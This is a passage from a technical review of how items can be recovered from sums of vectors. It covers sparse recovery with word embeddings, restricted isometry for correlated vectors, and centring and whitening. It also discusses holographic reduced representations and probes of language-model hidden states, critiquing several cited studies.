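If item i enters the sum with length rᵢ and the decoder uses unit vectors, the item scores rᵢ plus crosstalk with a standard deviation of √(Σrⱼ²/d). One item of length 10 among 49 of length 1 raises that standard deviation from 0.11 to 0.19, and about 140 absent items pass the threshold. Nearly all of them pass because they happen to point slightly towards the long item, so decoding that item first and subtracting it removes most of the error.

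Short items are a different problem, since an item of length 0.4 falls below the threshold without any crosstalk. Vompa (2026), in *High-probability guarantees for linear accessibility in feature superposition*, separates the directions of the items from their weights in the sum and proves a version of the one-set guarantee for weights of up to 1. If the smallest weight is r, the permitted error is r/2, and without noise the condition becomes

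d ≥ 8K ln(2N/δ)/r²

A smallest weight of 0.1 therefore requires 100 times the dimension. The proof still assumes that the directions are independent and uniformly random.

### Recovering the words of a text

Learned word vectors have several of these defects at once, and they are convenient to test because the words in each sum are known. In *A Compressed Sensing View of Unsupervised Text Embeddings, Bag-of-n-Grams, and LSTMs*, Arora, Khodak and colleagues (2018) added up the vectors of all the words in a text and tried to recover the words and their counts from the sum. They used texts from two collections common in sentiment research, SST and IMDB. The IMDB texts are on average more than ten times as long as the SST texts. The word vectors, of a type called Squared Norm, were trained on word co-occurrence in Amazon reviews. The paper compared them with random vectors of +1 and −1 entries,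 scaled to unit length.

For both kinds of vector, they used basis pursuit, the sparse recovery method described earlier, which finds the exact solution with the smallest sum of absolute weights. They scored the result by F1, which combines the share of recovered words that are correct with the share of true words recovered.

In tests with 50 to 1,600 dimensions, Arora and colleagues found that learned vectors needed about half as many dimensions as random ones for near-perfect recovery. They published the recovery rates only as curves. In a further test on 1,000 sets of words with d = 200, the learned vectors did better than random ones on real texts and worse on words picked at random. Since the decoder was the same throughout, the advantage must come from how the learned vectors fit the word combinations of real text.

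Other word vectors gave a similar but weaker result. After Arora and colleagues scaled them to equal length, 300-dimensional word2vec and GloVe vectors matched random vectors on SST and did better on IMDB. Only the Squared Norm vectors did well without this scaling.

These results do not contradict the calculations for dot-product decoding. Arora and colleagues found that the words closest to the sum were not always the words in the text. Some words in a text had a small or even negative dot product with the sum, so dot-product decoding would have missed them, but basis pursuit recovered them.

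Greedy methods fall between the two approaches. Orthogonal matching pursuit picks the word with the highest dot product, subtracts the best fit of all the words chosen so far, and repeats on the remainder. Arora and colleagues report that it generally worked poorly, probably because it depends on low cosines. However, a version restricted to positive weights recovered texts from Squared Norm vectors almost as often as basis pursuit did. It performed badly with GloVe vectors, even though the two sets were trained for similar purposes.

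They also represented combinations of neighbouring words by binding their vectors through component-wise multiplication. They proved that sums of such products preserve the information when the vectors are random. Learned vectors showed no recovery advantage for these combinations comparable to the one they showed for single words.

### A plane between present and absent words

Low cosines are sufficient for sparse recovery but not necessary. Arora and colleagues offer a weaker condition, the supporting hyperplane property, which applies when all weights are positive, as word counts are. It requires a plane that contains the vectors of all the words in the text and has every other word vector, together with the origin, on one side. Put another way, there must be a direction h with

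- h · xᵢ = 1 for every word in the text
- h · xⱼ < 1 for every other word

To see why this is enough, take any non-negative weights wⱼ that reproduce the sum s. Then h · s = Σ wⱼ(h · xⱼ), which is at most Σ wⱼ and equals it only if all the weight lies on words in the text. The true counts therefore have a total of exactly h · s, while any weights that give weight to an absent word have a larger total, so basis pursuit does not select them. If the vectors of the text's words are also linearly independent, the true counts are the only solution left.

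Dot-product decoding always uses the sum itself as the direction h, whereas sparse recovery can succeed if any suitable direction exists. In the earlier example of ten stored cluster members and one stored unrelated item, dot-product decoding gave the unrelated item the same score as the cluster members that were not stored. Suppose each cluster member is √0.1 m + √0.9 eᵢ and the unrelated item is u, where m, u and all the eᵢ are orthogonal unit vectors. Then the direction h = Σeᵢ/√0.9 + u, with the sum taken over the ten stored members, gives 1 for all eleven stored items and 0 for the absent members.

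Arora and colleagues suggest that training makes such a plane easier to find because it places words that occur together close to one another and far from other words. In 500 sampled texts, learned vectors satisfied the condition more often than random ones. Khodak's 2018 thesis, *On the Compressed Sensing Properties of Word Embeddings*, which is based mostly on the same joint work, shows that linear programming can efficiently check the condition for a given set of words.

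The condition identifies the texts that basis pursuit can recover, but it does not explain why training produces vectors that satisfy it. Arora and colleagues consider a model in which a text has a single topic vector and words close to that vector are more likely to appear. They acknowledge that this model does not easily explain the recovered words whose dot product with the sum was small or negative, and they leave a full explanation to later work.

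Another reason for basis pursuit's tolerance is that multiplying all codebook vectors and the sum by the same invertible matrix does not change its answer, since exactly the same lists of weights still reproduce the sum. Stretching some directions and squeezing others can reduce the effective dimension from 4,096 to 100 and make dot-product decoding useless, yet basis pursuit returns the same list as before. This holds only if the sum is exact, since noise can hide the signal in the squeezed directions, and only if the vectors are not rescaled to equal length after stretching. Uneven variance is therefore an unlikely reason for the poor recovery of random word sets, and high cosines between particular words are a more plausible one.

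### From two words to thirty-six

Summers-Stay, Sutor and Li (2018), in *Representing Sets as Summed Semantic Vectors*, compared decoders directly, using averages of 300-dimensional word vectors and a dictionary of 100,000 words:

| Decoder | Words recovered |
|---|---|
| Nearest neighbours | 2 |
| LASSO with a fixed penalty | 5 |
| LASSO with screening, then an exact solution | 36 |

Nearest-neighbour search ranks the dictionary by similarity to the average, which is equivalent to dot-product decoding when the vectors have equal length. By the Gaussian estimate, random vectors of the same size would allow about nine words before an absent word outranks a stored one in half of all sums. The learned vectors did considerably worse than this estimate. Uneven variance alone would explain a limit of two if the effective dimension were around 45 to 75, but near-synonyms would have a similar effect,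 and we can't separate the two causes using this experiment.

LASSO chooses weights that minimize the squared error plus a penalty, λ times the sum of the weights' absolute values. A large λ discards words that belong in the set, and a small one lets in too many others. Summers-Stay and colleagues therefore used a screening method to search efficiently over λ from 0 to 1, collected every word that received a nonzero weight at any value, and kept the 300 with the highest weights. The vectors have 300 components, which gives 300 equations for the 300 unknown weights, so an exact solution is possible. If all the right words are among the 300, the method recovers the set and its weights exactly.

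Summers-Stay and colleagues compared their experiments with a theory of random vectors that counts the faces of high-dimensional polytopes. For a dictionary of 10,000 words, the theory predicts that recovery succeeds in most cases for up to 11 words in 100 dimensions, 41 in 300 and 97 in 600. It predicts that recovery always succeeds below 3, 11 and 25 words, respectively. The experiments agreed fairly well with the first set of limits. They justify using the theory by noting that a normal distribution with mean zero describes their word vectors well. That distribution need not be isotropic, because an invertible stretching leaves the number of faces unchanged. The theory can therefore hold for vectors that nearest-neighbour search decodes badly.

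The first set of limits is approximately d/(2 ln(N/d)) when d/N is small, which gives 11, 43 and 107. The same expression gives about 26 for 300 dimensions and 100,000 words. The 36 words recovered with screening exceed this, although Summers-Stay and colleagues do not state the success rate for that count. At least under sparse recovery, there is no sign that the learned vectors are worse than random ones.

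Related words were easier to recover. Summers-Stay and colleagues chose a word at random, listed its nearest neighbours and summed a random half of them. With a dictionary of 538,116 words, they recovered more than 90 related words, compared with about 20 in the general case at the same dimension. They also recovered all 90 entries of a Wikipedia list of fruits from one 600-dimensional vector.

Dot-product decoding would work especially poorly on such sets, because the neighbours left out of the sum would score almost as high as those in it. The same similarity helps the screening method. If 90 words are half of a neighbourhood, the whole neighbourhood has only 180 words, so once screening has narrowed half a million candidates down to that region, they all fit within the 300 that the exact solution can handle. The result therefore depends partly on how the sets were built. A set of 90 words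 scattered through a neighbourhood of several thousand would be a harder test.

Better decoders also help with random vectors. *A Survey on Hyperdimensional Computing aka Vector Symbolic Architectures, Part I* (2021) lists several methods that go beyond nearest-neighbour search, including the work of Summers-Stay and colleagues. The best of these methods reach 1.2 bits per component, compared with a peak of slightly over 0.5 for the one-step decoding that Frady and colleagues analysed.

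### Guarantees for correlated vectors

Most theorems about sparse recovery rely on the restricted isometry property. A codebook has this property if, for every weighted sum of up to K items, the length of the sum differs from the length of the weight vector by at most a fraction ε. Sparse recovery then works for every set and tolerates noise. Independent random vectors have the property when d is of order (K/ε²) ln(N/K).

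*Restricted Isometry Property under High Correlations* (Kasiviswanathan and Rudelson, 2019) extends this to vectors with correlated components. The codebook is a product XR, where R is a random matrix with one independent column per item and X is a fixed matrix that stretches, squeezes or mixes the components. They show that the property holds, after rescaling, if the stable rank of X is at least of order (K/ε²) ln(N/K). The stable rank, tr Σ/λ_max, is the total variance divided by the variance in the strongest direction. It replaces the dimension d, much as the effective dimension D does for dot-product decoding.

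The stable rank cannot exceed the effective dimension, and it can be far smaller. Suppose one direction of a 4,096-dimensional codebook has 10% of the variance and the other 4,095 share the rest equally. The effective dimension is about 98, but the stable rank is only 10. Even if the unspecified constant in the theorem were 1, the guarantee would not cover even one item from a codebook of 32,000, since ln 32,000 is 10.4, which is more than the stable rank. Yet basis pursuit on an exact sum would work as well as it does with isotropic vectors, because the stretching is invertible. So although the theorem's condition guarantees recovery when it holds, we can infer little about whether recovery is possible when it fails.

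Binding makes the requirement stricter. When X transforms items that are component-wise products of two random vectors, Kasiviswanathan and Rudelson require X to have a stable rank of order K² ln(N²/K), where N is now the number of vectors before binding. For products of three or more vectors, K² becomes K³. Without the transformation, a dimension roughly proportional to K is enough. They could not prove that a stable rank linear in K is enough for the transformed products, and they consider it plausible that it isn't. This case resembles a network layer that multiplies a sum of bound pairs by a weight matrix, although trained weights and vectors may not meet the theorem's assumptions.

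The word "correlations" in the paper's title refers to those between components within a vector. The columns of R remain independent, so the theorem covers uneven variance but not similarity between particular items. Learned codebooks break the property because their items can be similar. For example, if two unit-length word vectors have a cosine of 0.8, combining them with weights +1 and −1 gives a vector of length √(2 − 1.6) ≈ 0.63, less than half the √2 that orthogonal vectors would give.

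The condition of Peng and colleagues, which uses γ to limit how far items can cancel, is only the lower bound of the restricted isometry property. If two different lists of K weights produced the same vector, their difference would give a zero-length combination of at most 2K items, which the condition rules out when γ is above zero. The vector therefore determines the list, however similar the items are.

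Similar items still make the reading more sensitive to noise. An error of length e in the vector can cause an error of up to e/γ in the weights. For a pair with cosine c, γ is at most √(1 − c), so the error can grow about threefold at a cosine of 0.9 and tenfold at 0.99. A decoder may then assign some of the weight of "Run" to "run", even though the two could be distinguished without noise.

### Tests on transformer activations

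The true items in a transformer's hidden states are unknown, so researchers can only measure how well a decoder's output reproduces the state. Vompa trained sparse autoencoders with three kinds of decoder on one layer each of Qwen3-4B, a language model, and CLIP, an image model. Each autoencoder could use 32 directions per input, from a list with four times as many directions as the hidden state has dimensions. The one-step decoder computes all the weights at once. Iterative hard thresholding repeatedly corrects the weights and keeps the 32 largest, while matching pursuit finds one direction at a time and subtracts its contribution. The table gives the share of variance that each decoder reproduced and how much the model's loss rose when the reconstruction replaced the original state.

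| Decoder | CLIP, variance | CLIP, rise in loss | Qwen3-4B, variance | Qwen3-4B, rise in loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One step | 0.700 | 0.056 | 0.9989 | 0.100 |
| Hard thresholding, 16 rounds | 0.758 | 0.026 | 0.9988 | 0.132 |
| Matching pursuit, 32 rounds | 0.762 | 0.020 | 0.9990 | 0.041 |

Both iterative methods helped with CLIP. With Qwen3-4B, matching pursuit cut the rise in loss by more than half, but 16 rounds of hard thresholding made it worse. Vompa attributes the difference to the weights, which fall off steeply in the language model and more gently in CLIP. Matching pursuit removes the largest contributions before they can distort the smaller ones, a remedy that follows from the calculation for unequal lengths.

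The shares of variance for Qwen3-4B are almost identical, although the losses differ widely. This is probably due to massive activations, which arise in an earlier layer of this model. A decoder that reproduces them scores close to 1 even if it reproduces the rest poorly.

These results don't isolate the effect of similar directions, because each autoencoder learned its own directions along with its decoder. Vompa also calls the link between the theory and language models speculative, and notes that the theorem assumes uniform directions, which nothing guarantees.

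*Stop Probing, Start Coding* (2026) tests an autoencoder's encoder and its learned directions separately, using data with known features, ten of them active at a time. When sparse recovery was run anew on each input, its correlation score rose sharply to near-perfect once the dimension passed roughly the theoretical threshold. Sparse autoencoders scored between 0.2 and 0.5 at every dimension tested. Replacing their one-step encoder with sparse recovery closed the gap only when new directions were learned as well. Poor recovery of a language model's features is therefore not by itself evidence that the model's own directions are too similar, because the autoencoder may have estimated those directions badly.

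Nobody seems to have repeated the word-recovery experiment with a transformer's token embeddings. This would need only the embedding matrix and a collection of texts, so it would avoid the problem of unknown features.

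## Can centring, whitening or training restore near-orthogonality?

Sparse recovery changes how one decodes a sum but leaves the codebook unchanged. One can instead change the vectors, either by correcting them after training or by training a network to produce vectors that behave like random ones.

### Four corrections to one covariance matrix

Suppose a network produces vectors with three coordinates. Their mean has length 6, and they vary around it with the covariance matrix

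```
     16    0    0
Σ =   0    1    0.5
      0    0.5  1
```

The first coordinate is an outlier dimension, and the other two have a correlation of 0.5. The average dot product of two independent vectors is 6² = 36, two-thirds of their average squared length of 54. Subtracting the mean from every vector brings the average dot product to zero but leaves the covariance matrix Σ unchanged, so the centred vectors still vary mainly in one direction.

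Three further corrections change Σ. Removing the leading principal components deletes the directions with the most variance. Parupudi (2026), in *Anisotropy Decides Cosine vs. Rank Metrics for Text Embeddings*, credits this method to Mu and Viswanath (2018), who applied it to word embeddings. Standardising divides each coordinate by its standard deviation. Timkey and van Schijndel used it to correct cosine similarity in models with outlier dimensions. Whitening rescales the vectors along their principal components so that the variance is 1 in every direction.

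| Correction | Variances along the principal components | Effective dimension |
|---|---|---|
| Centring only | 16, 1.5, 0.5 | 1.25 |
| Centring, then removing one component | 1.5, 0.5 | 1.6 |
| Centring, then standardising | 1.5, 1, 0.5 | 2.6 |
| Centring, then whitening | 1, 1, 1 | 3 |

Standardising works well here because the dominant direction lies along one coordinate. If all three coordinates had a variance of 1 and pairwise correlations of 0.9, standardising would change nothing and the effective dimension would stay at 1.1. Whitening would still raise it to 3.

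Whitening replaces x by Σ^(−1/2)(x − m), where m is the mean and Σ is the covariance matrix. The dot product of two whitened vectors is therefore (x − m)ᵀΣ⁻¹(y − m). Applying the probe Σ⁻¹(y − m) for each item y to the centred vectors gives the same score, so whitening is a special case of linear reading with separate probes. Whitening also magnifies noise, because a direction with one ten-thousandth of the average variance grows by a factor of 100 relative to a direction of average variance, along with any error in it.

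Whitening and component removal are linear, so they also work on an existing sum. Centring a sum of K items requires knowing K, because the sum contains K copies of the mean, m. If K is unknown, projecting out the direction of m is an alternative.

None of these corrections makes the items independent of one another. Suppose 32,000 vectors in 4,096 dimensions form 16,000 pairs of near-twins, with a cosine of 0.8 within each pair and random directions otherwise. The set is already close to isotropic, so whitening lowers the cosine within a pair only to about 0.76. When there are fewer vectors than dimensions, whitening can separate each vector from all the others. For example, whitening 1,000 linearly independent vectors in 4,096 dimensions gives every pair a cosine of −0.001, including near-twins. This is useful for a fixed codebook with little noise, but it doesn't guarantee near-orthogonality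 for vectors outside the sample.

### Random projection and random binding

Multiplying learned vectors by a random matrix makes them look more like hypervectors but doesn't make them nearly orthogonal. Such a projection roughly preserves angles, by the Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma. Two vectors with a cosine of 0.9 still have a cosine of about 0.9 (±0.003) after projection to 4,096 dimensions, and rounding the result to +1 and −1 lowers it only to 0.71. The projection does change how information is spread over the components, because it distributes an outlier dimension across all of them.

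That even spread helps when the next step is binding. Take two learned vectors x and y and bind them to different random ±1 vectors p and q. The dot product of the results is

(x ⊙ p) · (y ⊙ q) = Σᵢ xᵢyᵢpᵢqᵢ

The random signs make this zero on average, however similar x and y are. Its typical size is √(Σᵢ xᵢ²yᵢ²), which is 1/√d for unit vectors with components of equal size. If one coordinate holds half the squared length of both vectors, the typical size is at least 0.5, so it helps to spread out the outlier first.

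Random roles therefore protect a stored filler from the other pairs in a sum, but they don't help tell it apart from similar fillers. After unbinding, an absent filler with a cosine of 0.9 to the right one scores only 0.1 less on average. With 50 pairs in 4,096 dimensions, the absent filler would outscore the right one about 2% of the time, and a lookup in a codebook with hundreds of such fillers would often return the wrong one.

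*Hyperdimensional computing as a framework for systematic aggregation of image descriptors* (Neubert and Schubert, 2021) combines these steps in a system that lets a robot recognise places. The system uses image descriptors, which are vectors that a network computes from a photograph or a small region of one. It projects the descriptors randomly to 4,096 dimensions, scales them to unit length and subtracts the mean. For descriptors of regions, it computes a separate mean for each image.

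Neubert and Schubert found that centring moved the similarities between different places towards zero and separated them better from the similarities between two views of the same place. This improved both near-orthogonality and recognition, but they show the improvement in near-orthogonality only as a histogram and do not report the improvement in recognition separately.

They then bound each image's 200 region descriptors to vectors for their positions and summed the results. They tested the method on 23 pairs of image sequences, many recorded in different seasons or at different times of day. Its average precision, a measure of recognition quality with a maximum of 1, was 0.70, compared with 0.58 for the best other method that uses one vector per image. Comparing all regions of two images individually, with their positions, gave 0.76. These results depend on the whole method, including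 the choice of descriptor and the position vectors, so they don't measure centring's contribution.

### The angles a language model uses

An engineer who stores hidden states as items can choose whichever correction decodes best. But the corrected angles may not describe the network itself, because many sets of angles are compatible with the same predictions.

Adding the same vector v to every output vector wⱼ adds h · v to all of a language model's final scores h · wⱼ, which doesn't change the softmax output. Subtracting the mean output vector therefore leaves the predicted probabilities unchanged. Replacing every wⱼ with Awⱼ and h with (Aᵀ)⁻¹h, for any invertible matrix A, leaves the scores themselves unchanged but can change the angles between output vectors almost arbitrarily.

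Park, Choe and Veitch (2024), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, propose a way to choose among these geometries. They call two concepts causally separable if one can vary them independently. Language and gender are an example, since "king", "queen", "roi" and "reine" cover all four combinations. A causal inner product is one under which the directions of separable concepts are orthogonal. With an additional independence assumption, they arrive at

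⟨v, w⟩ = vᵀC⁻¹w

where C is the covariance matrix of the output vectors over the vocabulary. This is the dot product after whitening. They estimated the directions of 27 concepts in Llama 2 7B from pairs of words, and most separable concepts came out nearly orthogonal. The ordinary dot product gave a similar picture in that model, so the experiment is weak evidence that whitening reveals something the raw vectors hide. The derivation also leaves a positive scale factor for each of d basic directions undetermined, and Park and co-authors set all of them to 1.

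*The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models* (Park and co-authors, 2024) extends the idea to categories within categories. It predicts that the vector for "animal" is orthogonal to the difference between the vectors for "bird" and "animal", so that specifying that an animal is a bird does not change how it is represented as an animal. The paper reports this pattern for more than 900 concepts from WordNet, a database of word meanings, in Gemma and Llama 3 models.

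Nested sets of unrelated words produce the same pattern. Take n orthogonal unit vectors, let a be their average, and let b be the average of any k of them. Then a · a = 1/n and b · a = 1/n, so

a · (b − a) = 0

The k words don't need to have anything in common. Whitened output vectors are not exactly orthogonal, but for random sets the remaining cosines mostly average out. Park and co-authors use a more elaborate estimate than a plain average, so this calculation is not conclusive on its own. *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* (Golechha and co-authors, 2025) makes the same objection more generally. It argues that the orthogonality results are trivially true in high-dimensional spaces, and reports the same patterns in settings where the theory gives no reason to expect them.

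Orthogonality after whitening is too easy to obtain to show that a model uses the whitened geometry. Behavioural evidence would be more convincing, for example if changing a hidden state along whitened directions altered one concept with fewer side effects than changing it along raw directions.

### When the leading directions carry signal

Whitening equalizes variance across directions, but the directions with the most variance can be the ones that matter for the task, as in Coskun and colleagues' question-answering experiment.

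Parupudi's comparison of similarity measures shows both cases. It covers 19 measures, each applied to 19 models that turn sentences into vectors. The measures include cosine, Euclidean distance and rank correlation, which compares the order of the coordinates instead of their values. Parupudi scored each measure by its correlation with labels from seven datasets of sentence pairs. The labels indicate how similar the two sentences are or whether one follows from the other.

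The results depended on how much of the variance lay in a single coordinate. In the ten models where this share was below 1%, the best alternative beat cosine by an average of only 0.001. In the other nine, the best alternative gained 0.055. Choosing the best of many measures inflates this gain, but rank correlation alone gained 0.053. GPT-2 was the most extreme, with 41% of its variance in one coordinate.

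Parupudi then removed the ten leading principal components. In the nine concentrated models, cosine's average score rose from 0.324 to 0.417, and the alternatives' advantage over cosine shrank by 87%. Removing ten random directions reduced that advantage by only 10%, so the effect is specific to the leading components. In the other ten models, removing the leading components lowered cosine's score by 0.014. These models had averaged 0.602 before the removal, far above what the concentrated models reached after it. Most of them had been trained specifically for sentence comparison, and correcting the geometry afterwards cannot replace that training.

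Rank correlation handles outlier dimensions well because even a huge value counts only as the highest rank. In the earlier example with 768 coordinates, one of which is always 100, the mean cosine is 0.93 but the mean rank correlation is about 0.004. A hyperdimensional system would have to convert each item's coordinates to ranks before bundling, since ranking the coordinates after bundling is not equivalent. Converting to ranks also doesn't remove a shared direction that involves many coordinates, because the coordinates then have a similar order in every item.

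### Fixing the Fourier coefficients

A network can also work with suitable vectors from the start. Ganesan, Gao and colleagues (2021) studied this in *Learning with Holographic Reduced Representations*, for a variant of hyperdimensional computing that binds vectors by circular convolution. The Fourier transform rewrites a d-dimensional vector as d complex coefficients, each with a magnitude and a phase. Binding multiplies the corresponding coefficients of two vectors, and exact unbinding divides the products by one vector's coefficients to recover the other's.

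Division is unstable when a coefficient is small. In a normally distributed random vector with an average squared length of 1, about 1% of the coefficients have a magnitude below 0.1, and dividing by one of these amplifies any noise more than tenfold. The traditional remedy is an approximate inverse that reverses the phases and ignores the magnitudes. This avoids the division but distorts the result, so the recovered vector has a cosine of only 0.71 with the original even when the memory holds a single pair.

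Ganesan and colleagues divide every coefficient by its own magnitude before using a vector:

π(x) = F⁻¹(…, F(x)ⱼ/|F(x)ⱼ|, …)

All magnitudes are then 1, and the approximate inverse becomes exact. Researchers call such vectors unitary. In a test with 256 dimensions, Ganesan and colleagues report that readings stayed around 1 for present pairs and 0 for absent pairs, even with 1,024 pairs in the sum. These values can only be averages, because crosstalk from that many pairs has a standard deviation of √(1,024/256) = 2, which makes individual readings unreliable even with ideal random vectors.

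The projection makes the inverse stable and gives all vectors the same length, but it doesn't make them nearly orthogonal. The cosine of two unitary vectors is the average of cos(θⱼ − φⱼ), where θⱼ and φⱼ are their phases. If the phases of all vectors are spread evenly within 30 degrees of a common pattern, the mean cosine is 0.91. Near-orthogonality still requires random or well-spread phases, which Ganesan and colleagues obtained by drawing the vectors at random.

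They used the method to classify documents with up to 670,000 possible labels. Each label had a fixed random vector, and the network learned to output a vector of 400 or 3,000 components from which unbinding and dot products recover the right labels. Without the projection, the network did no better than guessing. With it, the accuracy of the top-ranked label compared as follows with an ordinary output layer in the same simple network:

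| Dataset | Ordinary output layer | Holographic output |
|---|---|---|
| Bibtex | 46.4% | 60.3% |
| Delicious-200K | 21.8% | 44.9% |
| Wiki10-31K | 80.4% | 81.1% |
| Amazon-670K | 34.6% | 19.9% |

Ganesan and colleagues suggest that the method has difficulty distinguishing 670,000 label vectors. The Gaussian estimate makes this unlikely. If a document has ten labels, random vectors with 3,000 components give crosstalk with a standard deviation of 0.06, and even the highest-scoring of 670,000 absent labels would typically score below 0.3. The problem is probably that the network predicts the sum inaccurately.

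They also trained the label vectors on Wiki10-31K. Accuracy among the top five labels changed by less than 0.4 percentage points in four of five configurations and fell by 1.6 points in the smallest. The trained vectors were no better than random ones, as in the memory experiment of Frady and colleagues.

### Networks that output holographic vectors

Fixed random vectors have no connection to what they represent. *Learning Holographic Reduced Representations with Clifford Variational Autoencoders* (Abid and Furlong, 2026) instead introduces Clifford-VAE, a network that learns unitary vectors from images. It is an autoencoder, which compresses an image into a vector and reconstructs the image from it. Every Fourier coefficient of the vector has magnitude 1 by design, so the network sets only the phases. One term in its training objective pulls the phases towards a uniform distribution, which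 the projection alone does not provide.

At d = 128, the learned vectors matched random unitary vectors in tests of bundling and of repeated binding and unbinding, while vectors from ordinary autoencoders deteriorated after a few rounds of binding. At low dimensions, the learned vectors worked better than random ones for retrieving fillers from role–filler pairs, but the difference disappeared above d = 512.

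The objective's two parts conflict with each other. A network could satisfy the uniformity term perfectly by ignoring the image and producing random phases, which would be ideal hypervectors but carry no information about the image. Something like this may have happened on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes. A simple classifier with 1,000 labelled examples identified the class from the vector in 29.9% of cases at d = 128 but only 13.7% at d = 4,096, compared with 10% for guessing. On FashionMNIST, which has simpler pictures of clothing, accuracy fell only from 78.4% to 76.2%. Good results in bundling tests therefore need to be accompanied by a separate test of what the vectors still represent.

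Velasquez Olivera, Thomas and Saad (2026), in *Disentanglement with Holographic Reduced Representations*, train an autoencoder whose compressed vector is itself a sum of bound pairs:

z = s₁ ⊗ v₁ + … + s_m ⊗ v_m

Here ⊗ is circular convolution. The role vectors sᵢ are random and fixed, while the fillers vᵢ come from a learned codebook. Each role is meant to represent one property of the image, such as an object's colour or size. The model averaged 0.68 over four datasets on a score for how well each role keeps to one property, compared with 0.65 for the best alternative.

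A penalty during training pushes the learned fillers towards the mean, length and variance of random hypervectors, but it does not push them apart. The mean in the penalty is a single average over all entries of the codebook, so a codebook of many copies of one typical hypervector would incur no penalty. The need to reconstruct different images prevents this, but nothing enforces small cosines between fillers. The fixed random roles keep the role-filler pairs from interfering strongly, for the same reason as in the calculation for random binding.

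The model also reconstructed images well after Velasquez Olivera and colleagues added noise to the compressed vector. An autoencoder that selects from a learned codebook without binding was about as robust, so the selection step probably explains most of this tolerance. Their theoretical limit on the information in z approaches 0.72 bits per component as the number of pairs grows. This limit treats the content of the other pairs as noise, so it applies to a decoder that reads each role separately, not to the better decoders mentioned earlier.

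### The Hyperdimensional Probe

Translating a language model's hidden states into hypervectors avoids changing the model at all. Bronzini and colleagues do this with their Hyperdimensional Probe, which they tested mainly on analogies such as "Denmark : krone = Mexico : peso". Each of 2,996 concepts has a vector in the random codebook described earlier (d = 4,096). The target for this analogy is

y = sign(Denmark ⊙ krone + Mexico ⊙ peso)

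The language model receives the analogy without its last word. Bronzini and colleagues take the hidden states at the last token from the upper half of the layers, group them into five clusters and add up the cluster averages. An encoder with 55 to 71 million parameters then learns to predict y from this sum. To read out the answer, they multiply the encoder's output by the vector for a concept such as Mexico and look for codebook vectors whose cosine with the product is above 0.1.

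Over six models, the encoder's outputs had an average cosine of 0.88 with the targets and matched 93% of their components. But the baseline is high, since an encoder that received shuffled hidden states still reached a cosine of 0.50 and matched 75%. The rounding step probably explains this baseline. A sum of two ±1 vectors is zero in half of its components, and if the sign function turns those zeros into −1, three-quarters of every target is −1. An output of all −1s would then have a cosine of 0.50 with the targets and match 75% of their components. The targets would also share a mean direction and have an average cosine of 0.25 with each other, even though the codebook vectors are nearly orthogonal.

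This doesn't harm the readout. With a perfect encoder, multiplying by Mexico gives peso a cosine of 0.5, while cosines for unrelated concepts stay within a few standard deviations of zero, with a standard deviation of 0.016. The threshold of 0.1 is more than six standard deviations from zero, so chance matches are very rare. Nearly all errors must therefore come from the language model or the encoder.

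For the main test, Bronzini and colleagues rephrased the analogies in the form "Denmark is to krone as Mexico is to". The table shows how often each method found the missing word. The logit lens applies the model's output matrix to its intermediate hidden states. The sparse autoencoder counts as correct if the word is among its ten most active features.

| Model | Model's next word | Logit lens | Sparse autoencoder | Probe |
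|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 medium | 27% | 30% | 6% | 69% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 35% | 47% | 60% | 89% |
| OLMo-2 32B | 53% | 71% | 53% | 88% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 8% | 77% | 60% | 87% |
| Average of six models | 35% | 54% | 46% | 83% |

In Llama 3.1 8B, the probe's accuracy fell to 8% when Bronzini and colleagues shuffled the hidden states and to 10% when they unbound with unrelated concepts. The probe therefore depends on information in the hidden states, but these controls don't show that this information includes "peso". The rephrased analogies use the same word pairs as the training data, and the encoder has learned to produce peso's vector when the state indicates Mexico and a currency. The encoder could supply the answer from its own parameters even if the language model had not computed it. Withholding some pairs from the encoder's training, or training it on wrong pairs, would test this.

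The comparison with the other methods is uneven for the same reason. The logit lens isn't trained on the analogies, and the sparse autoencoder is trained on the hidden states without the answers. A second experiment, on questions about Wikipedia articles, used bundles without binding, and its outputs matched the targets less closely. For Llama 3.1 8B, the cosine between output and target was 0.53, compared with 0.24 for shuffled inputs.

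Bronzini and colleagues' results support the claim that a flexible non-linear encoder can translate a model's hidden states into a chosen code. This is narrower than their conclusion that hypervectors can faithfully capture the features in those states. An encoder of this kind can map any distinguishable inputs to nearly orthogonal outputs, even inputs with pairwise cosines of 0.99. Another random codebook of the same size should work equally well, since the near-orthogonality is a property of the probe, not the language model.
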